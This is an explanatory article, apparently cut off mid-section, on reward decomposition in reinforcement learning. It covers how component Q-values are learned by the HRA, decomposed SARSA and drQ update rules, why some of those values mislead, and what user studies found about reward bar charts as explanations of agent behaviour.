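# Explaining a reinforcement-learning agent's overall behaviour with plots of its expected rewards by type

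## What is plotted: an agent's expected rewards, split by type

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Many such programs learn to forecast the reward that will follow each possible action and take the action with the highest forecast. The forecast is usually a single number, but reward decomposition splits it into several, one for each type of reward the designers have defined, such as progress made, fuel burned or crashes. Developers plot these numbers to see which rewards a trained program forecasts, at first for single decisions and more recently for whole ranges of situations.

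### Agent, reward and policy

Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the field's standard vocabulary in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook. The program that learns and decides is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of its situation, the state, and selects an action. One step later the environment returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. In one of their examples, a robot arm picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. The state might be the latest joint angles and velocities, and the actions might be the voltages applied to the motors. The reward might be +1 for each object placed, minus a small amount at each step for jerky motion.

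A policy is the rule an agent uses to pick an action in each state. Some policies always give the same action in a given state, while others assign a probability to each action. Training aims to find a policy that maximizes long-run reward, so a good action may reduce reward now but increase it later.

The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by this factor. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes at the next step, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. With a factor of 0, only the next reward counts. The return is the discounted sum of all rewards from a given moment onwards.

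Chance usually plays a part, so the same action in the same state can lead to different returns on different occasions. The total value, or Q-value, averages over them. It is the discounted sum of future reward the agent expects if it takes a given action now and then follows its policy:

Q(s, a) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here s is the state, a the action, γ the discount factor, R₁ the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and E the average over everything that could happen under the policy. Q-values therefore depend on the policy. A driving agent that brakes late and one that brakes early will have different Q-values at the same spot on the road, even if the designers reward both in the same way, because different things will happen to them next.

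An agent can learn Q-values from experience. In a small problem, it could keep a table of the average return that followed each action in each state, and these averages would approach the true Q-values with more visits. Most problems of interest have far too many states for a table, so a neural network estimates the values instead, with an accuracy that depends on the network and its training data.

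### Splitting the forecast by reward type

Q-values show which action an agent ranks highest and by what margin, but not why. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a racing game in which the agent's car swerves. Swerving may bring the car closer to the goal, or it may avoid a penalty for crashing into an obstacle. Either would raise the Q-value of swerving, and the Q-value alone doesn't show which one did.

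Often the environment already has the missing information but discards it. The robot arm's reward has one part for placing objects and one for jerkiness, which the environment adds together before passing them on. Juozapaitis and colleagues point to an agent for the video game Dota 2 that received only the sum of more than ten quantities, including kills, deaths and net worth.

Each named part of such a sum is a reward type. Reward decomposition keeps the reward types separate in training, so the agent learns a component value for each one, which is the part of the total value that comes from that type. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained driving agents on a simulated highway with three positive reward types, for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane.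 The agents had five actions: move left, move right, go faster, go slower or do nothing. Their network therefore output fifteen component values for every state, three per action. The agent added up the three values for each action and took the action with the largest sum.

Designers have some freedom in how they split the reward. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) uses nine reward types for Lunar Lander, a standard test problem in which the agent must land a spacecraft gently. Four are a reward for landing, a penalty for crashing, and penalties for using the main engine and the side engines. The other five are shaping rewards, which are extra rewards that guide learning towards the real goal. They cover the craft's angle, position and speed, and whether its left and right legs are touching the ground.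 Juozapaitis and colleagues had earlier split the same game's reward into eight types, with one type covering both legs. Neither split is more correct, but a plot can only show the types that the designers defined.

### Why the parts add up

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 expects +1 for progress at each of the next three steps and a penalty of 2 at the third, after which the run ends. The table shows each reward after discounting.

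| | First step | Second step | Third step | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 2.71 |
| Penalty | 0 | 0 | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.81 | 1.09 |

The component values are 2.71 for progress and −1.62 for the penalty, and the total value is 1.09. An agent without reward decomposition would work along the bottom row, adding the rewards at each step and then summing over time. An agent with reward decomposition sums each reward type over time and then adds the types. Both methods give the same result, shown in the corner. A slower and safer action that earned 0.4 for progress at each step and no penalty would have a total value of 1.08, almost the same as the first action's, and only the component values would show that the first action carries a penalty.

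MacGlashan and colleagues prove the general case in a few lines. Let the reward be a weighted sum of m reward types, R = w₁R₁ + … + wₘRₘ, where the subscripts now stand for types and no longer for time steps. Insert this sum into the definition of the Q-value. Then change the order of addition, as in the table, so that the discounted sum over time sits inside each reward type. What remains is the average of a sum, and the average of a sum always equals the sum of the averages, a property known as the linearity of expectation. It follows that

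Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a),

where each Qᵢ is the component value of one reward type under the agent's policy. The last step does not require the reward types to be independent of one another. That is fortunate, since a crash will generally put an end to progress as well.

The component values in this formula don't include the weights, so a developer can change a weight and recompute the total without further training. Doubling the weight of the penalty in the example gives 2.71 − 3.24 = −0.53. But this is the value of the old behaviour under the new weights. An agent trained with the doubled penalty might have learned to avoid it altogether, and MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of their method.

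The first of the proof's two conditions is that the reward is a weighted sum. Each reward type may depend on the state in as complicated a way as the designer likes, but a reward that multiplied progress by a safety score would not split into a progress part and a safety part. The sum must also include every part of the reward. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted soft actor-critic, an algorithm that adds to the reward a bonus for keeping the choice of action somewhat random, so they had to give this bonus its own component.

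The second condition is that every component value refers to the same policy. Suppose a delivery robot is in a corridor with a charging station worth 4 points behind the left door and a parcel worth 6 behind the right one. The run ends when it reaches either, and rewards are not discounted. If the charging forecast assumes the robot will head for the charger and the parcel forecast assumes it will head for the parcel, the forecasts are 4 and 6. They add up to 10 points, which no policy can collect. If the robot's policy is to fetch the parcel, the correct component values are 0 and 6. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that an earlier algorithm made this kind of error by training each component for its own best policy, and that the resulting values can produce misleading explanations. Other algorithms avoid the error by evaluating all components under one policy.

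### What a component value does and does not measure

A component value is a learned forecast of how much reward of one type will follow an action under the agent's own policy. Saying that the agent "expects" a crash penalty is shorthand for the number its network outputs.

That number can be wrong. The crash penalty in Lunar Lander is never positive, so a correct forecast of it can't be above zero. But MacGlashan and colleagues found that once their agent had learned to land, its crash forecasts tended to oscillate around zero, so it sometimes predicted a gain from crashing. They caution that value estimates represent "an agent's beliefs, not ground truth". To measure the actual rewards, a developer has to run the agent and add up the rewards of each type.

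When MacGlashan and colleagues forced the crash forecasts to have the correct sign, the forecasts became easier to interpret but the agent learned no better. An agent picks actions by their total expected reward, and errors in two components can cancel in that total. Good performance is therefore weak evidence that the split is accurate, and the split needs to be tested directly before anyone relies on it.

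A component value forecasts one part of a reward that the designers write and whose parts they name. It is not a goal written inside the agent. Sutton and Barto treat the computation of reward as part of the environment, even when it physically takes place inside a robot, because it defines the agent's task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. A component labelled "safety" forecasts the points the designers award under that label, which may or may not track safety. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find ways to capture them even at the cost of losing the game. Its component value for captures could be high and accurate even while it lost.

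Component values also can't be read off the list of rewards, because they add up everything the agent expects to collect and so depend on how often each reward occurs as well as its size. In the Pac-Man agents of Septon and colleagues, a normal pill earned 1 point, a power pill 5, and ghosts between 20 and 160 each, while dying lost 10. An agent trained on these rewards concentrated on normal pills, which earned the least, because the maze holds so many of them. Before their experiment, Septon and colleagues had to watch each agent's Q-values and actions over several full games to establish what it preferred.

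### From one decision to the whole policy

A local explanation accounts for one decision in one state, for instance by giving the component values behind one lane change, while a global explanation describes how the agent behaves over a wide range of states. Saulières (2026) makes much the same distinction in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, between explaining a choice of action and describing the whole policy, but adds that researchers have not agreed on a scheme for sorting their methods.

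Surveys classify reward decomposition differently. Saulières discusses it among methods that explain a choice of action. An earlier survey with the same main title, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, puts it with methods that explain behaviour through the training process and the structure of the task. Neither survey classifies it primarily as a way of explaining a whole policy. Each component value applies to one state and one action, so a global explanation has to combine a great many of them.

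Septon and colleagues observe that a local explanation can describe one decision in detail and still give no information about the agent's behaviour in other contexts. For example, a driving agent may forecast almost no crash penalty on an empty road, but this does not show what it forecasts in dense traffic. Examining every state is not feasible. The highway agents received 25 numbers describing each state, and even if each number could take only two values, there would be more than 33 million states, each with its own fifteen component values. Septon and colleagues instead showed the component values for a small set of states in which the choice of action made a large difference. This keeps the task manageable, but any weakness that appears only in other states will stay hidden.

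For a developer, the wider view is mainly a debugging tool. Saldiran, Hasanzade and colleagues (2024), in *Towards global explainability of artificial intelligence agent tactics in close air combat*, used reward decomposition to look for strengths and weaknesses in an agent's tactics across different combat situations, so that they could refine it. An operator, who has to work with the finished agent, would like to know beforehand in which situations its expected rewards change and which reward type comes to dominate there, since an explanation given after a decision is of limited use. Milani and colleagues note that it is hard to intervene when necessary, or to trust an agent to act reasonably and safely, without understanding how it works. They consider explanations of long-term behaviour critical for judging an agent's overall competence.

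The main plots are bar charts of the component values for a single decision, line charts of those values over time, and colour maps of them over a grid of states.

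## Learning component values that match the agent's policy, 2003 to 2019

An agent has to learn its component values before anyone can plot them. Researchers first split values to coordinate several learning programs or to make one program learn faster, not to explain behaviour. For those purposes, the components only had to add up to good decisions. For a chart, each component also has to be correct on its own.

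### Splitting values to coordinate and to learn faster

In *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Russell and Zimdars (2003) built a complex agent out of simpler sub-agents. Each sub-agent has its own reward function and learns its own Q-values. It passes these to a central arbitrator, which adds them up for each possible action and takes the action with the largest sum. If the sub-agents only recommended actions, the arbitrator could not find a good compromise, because it would have no information about how much worse the other actions would be. Some sub-agents can also ignore much of the state, which makes their learning problem far smaller.

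The paper already contained a warning against having each sub-agent use Q-learning on its own rewards. Each sub-agent then learns as though it alone chose the actions, and the agent's behaviour falls short of the best. If the sub-agents all use Sarsa, which learns from the actions the whole agent actually takes, the agent arrives at the best overall policy.

Fourteen years later, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, accepted that shortfall in return for speed. Their method, HRA, learns a separate value function for each part of the reward, because the value function for a whole task can be too complicated for a network to learn well. In one test, an agent had to collect five fruits placed among ten possible locations on a grid. The total value depends on where all the remaining fruits are, but the component for one location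 depends only on the agent's position and whether that location holds a fruit. HRA clearly outperformed DQN, a standard algorithm that learns only the total value, even though both used the same network.

The gain was larger in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where van Seijen and colleagues gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own reward function. The full game has on the order of 10⁷⁷ states, but each of HRA's nearly 1,800 value functions covered only about a thousand. From the game's usual starting position, HRA scored 25,304 points, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier program.

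Van Seijen and colleagues call a set of values consistent if an agent that always takes the highest-valued action behaves optimally, and they state that HRA's summed values are "generally not consistent". The Ms. Pac-Man agent's values were even further from a forecast of its own rewards, because its components estimated how well a character moving at random would do at reaching each location. The agent played excellently by choosing the best action according to these estimates, but a chart of them would have described random movement rather than the agent's own behaviour.

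Researchers still split values to speed up learning. Ramesh, Young and colleagues (2024), in *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, tested an agent that had to pick up a key at the first of 100 steps to reach a treasure at the last, while four random distractors gave small rewards in between. With separate component values, the algorithm could carry the predictable treasure reward back to the first step without the noise. The agent missed the treasure in 669 of 5,000 episodes on average, compared with at least 1,881 for versions that used one setting for all components.

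### The turn to explanation

In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (2018), Erwig, Fern and colleagues used split values for a new purpose, to explain the choices a program makes. In the programs they studied, the programmer leaves some choices open and reinforcement learning fills them in. To support the explanations, they let programmers label each reward with a type.

In their example, an agent has 100 steps to collect fruit on a grid. Lightning strikes at random, more often in some places than in others, and ends the game if it hits the agent. The reward has nine types, one for each of eight fruit locations and one for lightning. In one state the agent moved right, and the component values showed that this had a higher expected reward than moving down for almost every fruit location, and a lower risk from lightning.

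Erwig and colleagues noticed that their problem was the same as Russell and Zimdars's, with reward types in place of sub-agents, so they used the same Sarsa-style method. A year later, Juozapaitis and colleagues, including Erwig and Fern, examined whether such methods learn correct component values. They compared three algorithms that differ in a single step.

### Three update rules

All three algorithms learn one step at a time. The agent takes action a in state s, receives a reward r of each type c, and arrives in a new state s′. It then adjusts the component value of every reward type:

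Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

The target, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the discounted forecast from the new state. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the target. If the old estimate is 2, the target is 3 and α is 0.1, the new estimate is 2.1.

The forecast from the new state depends on which action a′ the agent takes there. During training, the agent doesn't always take the action it currently ranks highest. It also explores, usually by taking a random action some of the time, so that it can discover actions it has underrated. After training, developers normally switch exploration off, and the agent follows its greedy policy, taking the action with the highest total value in every state. A chart should describe this policy because it is the one an operator will see.

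| Algorithm | Next action a′ used in the update | Policy that the component values describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | For each reward type, the action with the highest value for that type alone | A different policy for each reward type |
| Decomposed SARSA | The action the agent takes next, including random exploration | The policy followed in training |
| Decomposed Q-learning (drQ) | The action with the highest sum over all reward types | The greedy policy |

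Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted drQ from a 2004 algorithm for teams of agents. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues had also studied its update rule in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They proved that if every component has access to the full state, the component updates add up to exactly the update that ordinary Q-learning would make to the total value. This is because all components use the same next action, the one with the largest summed forecast, so their forecasts add up to the largest total value available in the new state. Splitting the reward therefore leaves the learned behaviour unchanged, at least as long as the agent keeps its values in a table.

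HRA reverses this order by finding the maximum for each component first and then adding the maxima. Their sum is never smaller than the maximum of the summed values, and it is larger whenever the components have different best actions. HRA's total values therefore tend to be too high, most of all where the reward types conflict, which is often where a developer most wants an explanation.

### A worked example

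The delivery robot from the previous section shows the difference. The parcel behind the right-hand door is worth 6 points, and the charger behind the left-hand door is worth 4. This time the robot starts in a hall outside the corridor. Entering the corridor earns no reward in itself, and rewards are not discounted. The greedy policy is to enter and fetch the parcel, but in training, exploration makes the robot take the left-hand door one time in ten.

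After enough training, the three algorithms give these component values for entering the corridor:

| | Charging | Parcel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Decomposed SARSA | 0.4 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| drQ | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Rewards the greedy policy collects | 0 | 6 | 6 |

HRA calculates each component's value as if the robot will go through the door that is best for that component. Decomposed SARSA averages over the training runs, in which the robot reached the charger a tenth of the time and the parcel the rest. Only drQ uses the right-hand door for both components, so only its values match the rewards the trained robot will collect.

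All three robots would fetch the parcel, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. But a chart of the HRA robot's values would show 4 points of expected charging reward that the robot never receives.

HRA's error can also spoil the agent's behaviour. Laroche and colleagues analysed an agent that stands between two goals and can stay put. Suppose the robot in the corridor can wait, and the discount factor is 0.9. Under HRA's rule, waiting one step is worth 0.9 × 4 for charging plus 0.9 × 6 for the parcel, or 9 in total, while fetching the parcel is worth only 6. The robot therefore waits, and because it faces the same comparison at every step, it never leaves. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor.

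They found attractors in a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man too. In one, the character stands beside a wall, equally far from three fruits. With a discount factor above 0.5, HRA's rule gives pushing against the wall a higher value than approaching any fruit, since a move towards one fruit is a move away from the other two. In their experiments, HRA's rule achieved the best score with a discount factor of 0.4 but did very badly with 0.9. drQ's rule came close to the best score and still worked at 0.9.

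Lowering the discount factor can therefore make HRA work, but it makes distant rewards count for very little. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the HRA agent with the low discount factor could no longer detect distant fruits. The agent using drQ's rule outperformed it even when trained with noise of a hundred times the variance.

The error of decomposed SARSA grows with the damage that a random action can do. In the corridor, it moves only 0.4 points into the charging column. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues used this algorithm to train an agent for a strategy game in which it gained points for damaging enemy forts and lost points for damaging friendly ones. The share of random actions fell from 90% to 10% over training. The trained agent appeared never to attack a friendly unit if it had an alternative,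 yet in many cases it forecast large penalties for friendly damage even when it was attacking an enemy. Anderson and colleagues traced these forecasts to the learning rule, which had included the agent's exploratory attacks on friendly units. The chart would therefore have led a reader to expect harm that the agent was not going to do.

Exploring less does not fully solve the problem. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that an explanation compares the chosen action with actions the agent would normally avoid, and the agent can only learn accurate values for those by trying them. drQ lets the agent explore as much as it needs to, because its updates use the greedy action even when the agent takes a different one.

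### What the drQ theorem guarantees

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, as training goes on, drQ's component value for every state, action and reward type converges with probability one to the expected reward of that type under the optimal policy.

The theorem applies when there are finitely many states and actions and the agent keeps its values in a table with one entry per state, action and reward type. Training must also meet the two usual conditions for Q-learning: the agent updates every combination of state and action infinitely often, and the learning rates shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. A learning rate of 1/n at the nth update of an entry satisfies both requirements on the sums. The infinite sum keeps learning from stalling before the values are right, and the finite sum of squares keeps chance variation in the rewards from disturbing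 the values indefinitely.

Convergence is easier to prove for the total value than for its components, because the total follows ordinary Q-learning. The standard proof for Q-learning shows that each update, apart from random noise, brings the values closer to a fixed point. This argument doesn't directly apply to the components, because the greedy action used in their updates depends on all the components together and can keep changing early in training. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the argument holds after a finite number of updates, with the correct component values as the fixed point. Intuitively, once the totals are accurate enough, the greedy action stops changing, and the updates then estimate each component's value under one fixed policy.

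The theorem refers to the component values of the optimal policy, but these need not be unique when several policies tie for optimal. If the charger and the parcel were both worth 6 points, choosing either would be optimal. The total value would be 6 in both cases, but the component values would be 6 and 0 for one policy and 0 and 6 for the other. Near-ties cause a related difficulty in practice, because a tiny change in the totals can switch the policy and completely change how the total is divided between the components.

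A later paper, *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* by Fatemi and Tavakoli (2022), seems to contradict the theorem. They proved that a broad family of algorithms, including Q-decomposition, converges to the optimal total value. But they add that a single component's value has no meaning of its own, so it can't be read as, for example, the expected return from that component's rewards. They reason that every component uses the next action with the largest total value, so its value does not solve an optimality equation for its own rewards.

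The reason is sound, but for drQ the conclusion goes too far. A converged drQ component satisfies

Q_c(s, a) = E[r_c + γ Q_c(s′, π*(s′))],

where π*(s′) is the action that the optimal policy takes in the new state. This is the defining equation for the expected reward of type c when the agent follows π*, so the component does have a meaning. What remains of the objection is that the meaning depends on all the other reward types through the policy. If the parcel's worth fell from 6 points to 3, the robot would go to the charger instead, and the charging component for entering the corridor would jump from 0 to 4, although nothing about the charger had changed.

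The theorem does not extend to neural networks, which almost every agent of practical interest uses. Updating a table changes only one entry, but updating a network changes weights that many states share, so a correction in one state can introduce errors in others. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted DQN to build a network version of drQ, called drDQN. Like DQN, it trains on random samples of stored experience and uses an older copy of the network to compute the targets. For each sampled step, drDQN adds up the component values given by the older copy, finds the action with the largest sum, and uses that action in the target of every component. This is the same rule as in the table version, but the accuracy of the resulting values has to be tested by experiment.

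### CliffWorld: checking the components against exact values

Juozapaitis and colleagues made CliffWorld small enough that they could calculate the correct component values exactly. It is a grid whose cells can contain cliffs, gold bars, a monster or treasure, each with its own reward type. The agent loses 10 points for falling off a cliff and gains 10 for collecting gold bars. The upper treasure is worth 1 point and the lower one 15. The agent can move in four directions, and a move into the edge of the grid has no effect. An episode ends when the agent meets a cliff, the monster or a treasure, but not when it collects gold. The best policy is to go around and along the cliffs to the lower treasure while avoiding the monster.

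They trained agents with network versions of all three algorithms, using a discount factor of 0.99 and exploration that fell from 90% to 10%. At regular points in training, they took the agent's current greedy policy and used their complete knowledge of the grid to compute its true component values. They measured the average absolute difference between these and the values the agent had learned. The true values were always those of the agent's own policy, so an agent that behaved badly could still have scored well by predicting its bad results correctly.

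Agents trained with drDQN or decomposed SARSA learned the optimal policy, and their error fell almost to zero. HRA did not learn the task, and its error stayed large. Adding random movement to the grid gave similar results.

Decomposed SARSA's error was near zero even though the agent was still exploring in one step out of ten. Some error must have remained, but in this small world it was evidently slight next to HRA's. The same algorithm produced much more misleading values in the strategy game of Anderson and colleagues, so the CliffWorld result does not show that it is reliable in general.

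CliffWorld was also an easy test for drDQN. The networks were linear, and their input simply marked which cell the agent was in. Such a network works much like a table, with separate weights for every cell, so the experiment stayed close to the conditions of the theorem. It confirms that the update rule behaves as proved, but it is weak evidence about deep networks that have to generalise between states. When Juozapaitis and colleagues moved on to Lunar Lander, they found forecasts with impossible signs.

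HRA's failure is easiest to see in the cell directly below the treasure. The agent only had to move up to collect the treasure, but it kept moving right into the wall until the episode ran out. The cause was visible in the component values but not in the total values. HRA's forecasts for treasure were similar to those of the other agents, but it also forecast a gold reward for each of the three actions that did not end the episode.

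That gold lay among the cliffs. HRA had learned the gold component as though the agent would head for the gold at the next step, which was still possible after hitting the wall but not after taking the treasure. It had learned the treasure component as though the agent would take the treasure at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.99, a one-step delay lowers the forecast for the 15-point treasure by only 0.15 points, so even a small gold forecast gave hitting the wall a higher total value than taking the treasure. At the next step the agent was in the same cell with the same values, so it hit the wall again, and it never collected either the gold or the treasure.

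The wall is an attractor of the kind Laroche and colleagues had described two years earlier. They had proved that attractors can't occur if, for every component, no action is worse than losing a turn. They also noted that this guarantee doesn't apply to tasks that can end while some goals are still open. CliffWorld is such a task, because the agent can't collect gold after taking the treasure. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating one pellet rarely prevents the agent from eating another, which helps to explain why the HRA approach did so well there but failed in the much simpler CliffWorld.

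### What the update rule means for a chart

HRA's gold forecast was one of the numbers the agent added up to choose an action, and it was the reason the agent chose the wall, so a developer looking for the cause of the strange behaviour was right to look there. But it was false as a forecast of what the agent would go on to collect. For any agent that chooses actions by adding up its components, a chart of their values shows what went into the choice. The chart also shows what rewards to expect only if the update rule evaluated every component under the policy the agent follows and the network learned those values well.

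This matters for studies that adopted HRA after 2019. Septon and colleagues trained their highway and Pac-Man agents with HRA and describe updating each component individually. They checked that the highway agent learned about as well with a split reward as with an undivided one. But an agent can learn well even when its components assume incompatible futures, as the corridor robot shows. One highway agent earned 8 points for changing lanes and 5 for being in the right-most lane. The best policy for the first component is to keep changing lanes, while the best policy for the second is to move right and stay there, so both bars could be too high. They may still rank the agent's priorities correctly, but their heights are not reliable estimates of the points the agent will collect.

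Methods linked to HRA can differ in how they choose the next action in the training target. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) compares HRA with RD², a 2020 method that has a similar network with one output per reward source. Unlike HRA, RD² uses the next action with the largest summed value, as drQ does. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) credits HRA for its separate value functions but describes using them with PPO, an algorithm that trains a policy network directly. In such methods the critic normally estimates the value of the policy network's own behaviour, so training need not use HRA's separate maxima. A chart can be read as a forecast only if the training target uses the same next action for every component and the finished agent would take that action.

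## Charts of single decisions and what viewers learned from them, 2019 to 2026

The simplest chart of component values is a bar chart for one state. Each action has a group of bars, one per reward type, whose heights show the component values. Bars for expected penalties point downwards. The bars in a group add up to the action's total value, and the agent takes the action with the largest total.

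In Lunar Lander, which has four actions and eight reward types, a chart of one decision has 32 bars. A viewer who wants to know why the agent chose one action over another needs only some of them, and Juozapaitis and colleagues defined two ways to reduce the number of bars.

### Reward differences and minimal sufficient explanations

A reward difference explanation subtracts the component values of one action from those of another:

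Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason to prefer a₁, and a negative one a reason to prefer a₂. Suppose a driving agent overtakes a truck when it could have stayed behind.

| | Overtake | Stay behind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 14 | 8 | +6 |
| Smoothness | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Crash penalty | −5 | −1 | −4 |
| Fuel | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 5 | 1 | +4 |

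The difference chart has four bars where the full chart has eight, and its bars add up to the gap between the two actions' total values. But it leaves out whatever the two actions have in common, so an extra crash penalty of 50 on both would not change the chart.

With many reward types, even the difference chart can be too much to take in. A minimal sufficient explanation keeps only the critical reasons on each side. To find the reasons in favour of overtaking, a program adds up its disadvantages (4 + 1 = 5), then adds its advantages, largest first, until their sum exceeds 5. Progress alone, at +6, is enough, so overtaking would still have the higher expected reward if it were no smoother than staying behind.

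The program chooses disadvantages that show why every advantage it has kept is necessary. It removes the smallest of those advantages, adds up the rest, and finds the smallest set of disadvantages that exceeds this sum. In the example, progress is the only advantage kept, so the sum is 0 and either disadvantage would exceed it. By definition, the program picks the larger one, the crash penalty at −4. The explanation is that the agent overtakes for the sake of progress, despite a higher expected crash penalty.

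If the advantage in progress were only 4.5, the explanation would also need smoothness, for a sum of 7.5. Without smoothness the sum would be 4.5, and the crash penalty alone would not exceed that, so fuel would be needed too. The explanation would then include all four bars and be no shorter than the full chart. If an action is better on every reward type, it has no disadvantages to outweigh, and both sets are empty.

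A minimal sufficient explanation shows why one action ranks above another, but not by how much. The example keeps +6 and −4, which suggests a gap of 2, but the real gap is 4. The reasons also depend on the alternative. Compared with braking hard, the same overtaking manoeuvre might rank higher because it is smoother.

### What developers found in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues built an interface in which a developer loads a trained agent and a recorded run, steps through the run, and picks any two actions to compare. They tried it on their own Lunar Lander agents. In this version of the game, a safe landing earned 100 points and a crash lost 100.

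The agents trained with drDQN and decomposed SARSA landed safely, but the charts showed that shaping rewards almost entirely governed their choices. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared firing the main engine with doing nothing in a typical state near the landing pad, where they thought avoiding a crash should be the main consideration. The shaping rewards for speed and for distance to the pad dominated the minimal sufficient explanation, and the real objectives hardly influenced the decision. The same was generally true elsewhere in the run. A developer would want to know this because shaping rewards are only meant to guide learning towards the real objective.

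A difference chart leaves out any expected reward that two actions share. A lander that can recover from one idle step will land safely whichever action it takes, so its landing and crash forecasts would be nearly equal for both actions and almost cancel out. The small bars therefore show that these rewards rarely determined the agent's choice between actions, but the agent may still have expected a large reward for landing. A developer would have to check that in the full bar chart.

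The HRA agent never learned to land. It flew up out of the frame or toppled over and fell. A difference chart for a state shortly before a crash showed that the agent did nothing instead of firing an engine because doing nothing avoided expected penalties for fuel, speed and instability. A crash ends the run, so the agent receives no further penalties. Juozapaitis and colleagues attribute this behaviour to HRA optimising each reward component separately.

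The same agent also had very large positive forecasts for reward types that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights during training. They had used Adam, a common optimiser that adapts its step size, and early in training it could push a forecast slightly above zero. The training targets include the network's own forecasts, so the error fed back and grew. HRA's update rule probably made the errors worse, since it always picks the highest forecast for each reward type and so would favour forecasts that were too high. A developer who saw only total values would have been unlikely to notice the fault.

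In these case studies, the inventors of the charts examined agents they had trained themselves. The studies show that an expert can find real faults with the charts, but not how often experts would miss such faults or whether anyone else could read the charts.

### A controlled test in a strategy game

Anderson and colleagues showed reward bars to 124 people at Oregon State University. None were computer science majors or had taken an AI course, and 78% had played strategy games for at least ten hours. They watched an agent play a simplified game where it had to attack one of four objects on a map each turn. The agent's six reward types covered damaging and destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities.

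All participants saw the map, the agent's moves and the score. One group saw only these, a second also saw reward bars, a third also saw saliency maps, and a fourth also saw both. A saliency map highlights the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. Here the maps showed how much each reward bar depended on features such as an object's health or whether it was a friend or an enemy.

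Each session covered 14 decisions. Participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and the explanation for their group. At the end, they wrote how the agent made decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions for four basic concepts, worth 25% each, with small additions for finer points and deductions for errors.

| Groups compared on their descriptions | p-value | Share of the variation in scores explained |
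|---|---|---|
| Both explanations against neither | 0.005 | 12% |
| Everyone with reward bars against everyone without | 0.012 | 5% |
| Everyone with saliency maps against everyone without | 0.086 | 2% |

The last column follows from the test statistics that Anderson and colleagues published. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the group with neither. Reward bars helped on average but left 95% of the variation unexplained, so scores depended far more on who was looking at the chart than on whether it had bars.

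Reward bars and saliency maps helped people notice different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent tried to maximise its score, 36 had seen reward bars, as had 9 of the 13 who noted that it was concerned with its future score. Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, as 10 of the 15 who mentioned this had seen the maps.

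The bars also showed that the agent exaggerated its forecasts of damage to its own side, which Anderson and colleagues call its paranoia. Eight participants, all of whom had seen reward bars, pointed this out. One thought the agent was afraid of meeting a map with four friendly forts on it. Watching the game could not have revealed these forecasts, so this is good evidence that the bars give viewers information that the agent's behaviour does not, although the eight were a small share of the participants who saw the bars.

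The highest-scoring description shows that a viewer can read such a chart well and still form a false expectation. Its writer reasoned that the agent valued its own destruction positively because, with low health, it would have to attack allies to survive and would incur a massive penalty. The agent did choose its actions by these values, but much of the expected penalty was left over from random attacks during training, which the finished agent no longer made.

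Reward bars gave no consistent advantage in predicting the agent's next move, and no group improved over the session. In one decision, the key factor was the agent's own health, and everyone who saw only reward bars predicted wrongly. The bars show expected rewards but not the features of the situation behind them. In another decision, 77% of all participants wrongly expected the agent to attack an enemy tank, and 68% of those who predicted correctly had seen reward bars. Four decisions were so easy that at least three quarters of the group without explanations predicted them correctly.

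In three of the 14 decisions, the group shown both bars and maps made the worst predictions and the group shown neither made the best. On every decision, showing both also added more time than bars alone and maps alone added combined. People shown both ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups together.

### Reward bars combined with summaries of important states

Anderson and colleagues picked the 14 decisions themselves. Septon and colleagues tested whether it matters how the states are chosen. They used HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018 to summarise an agent's behaviour. The algorithm scores the importance of every state in recordings of the agent and selects the states with the highest scores. For the highway agents, the score was the gap in total value between the best and worst actions. For the Pac-Man agents, it was the gap between the best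 and second-best actions, because the game has redundant actions that always have low values. The Pac-Man version also avoided picking similar-looking states.

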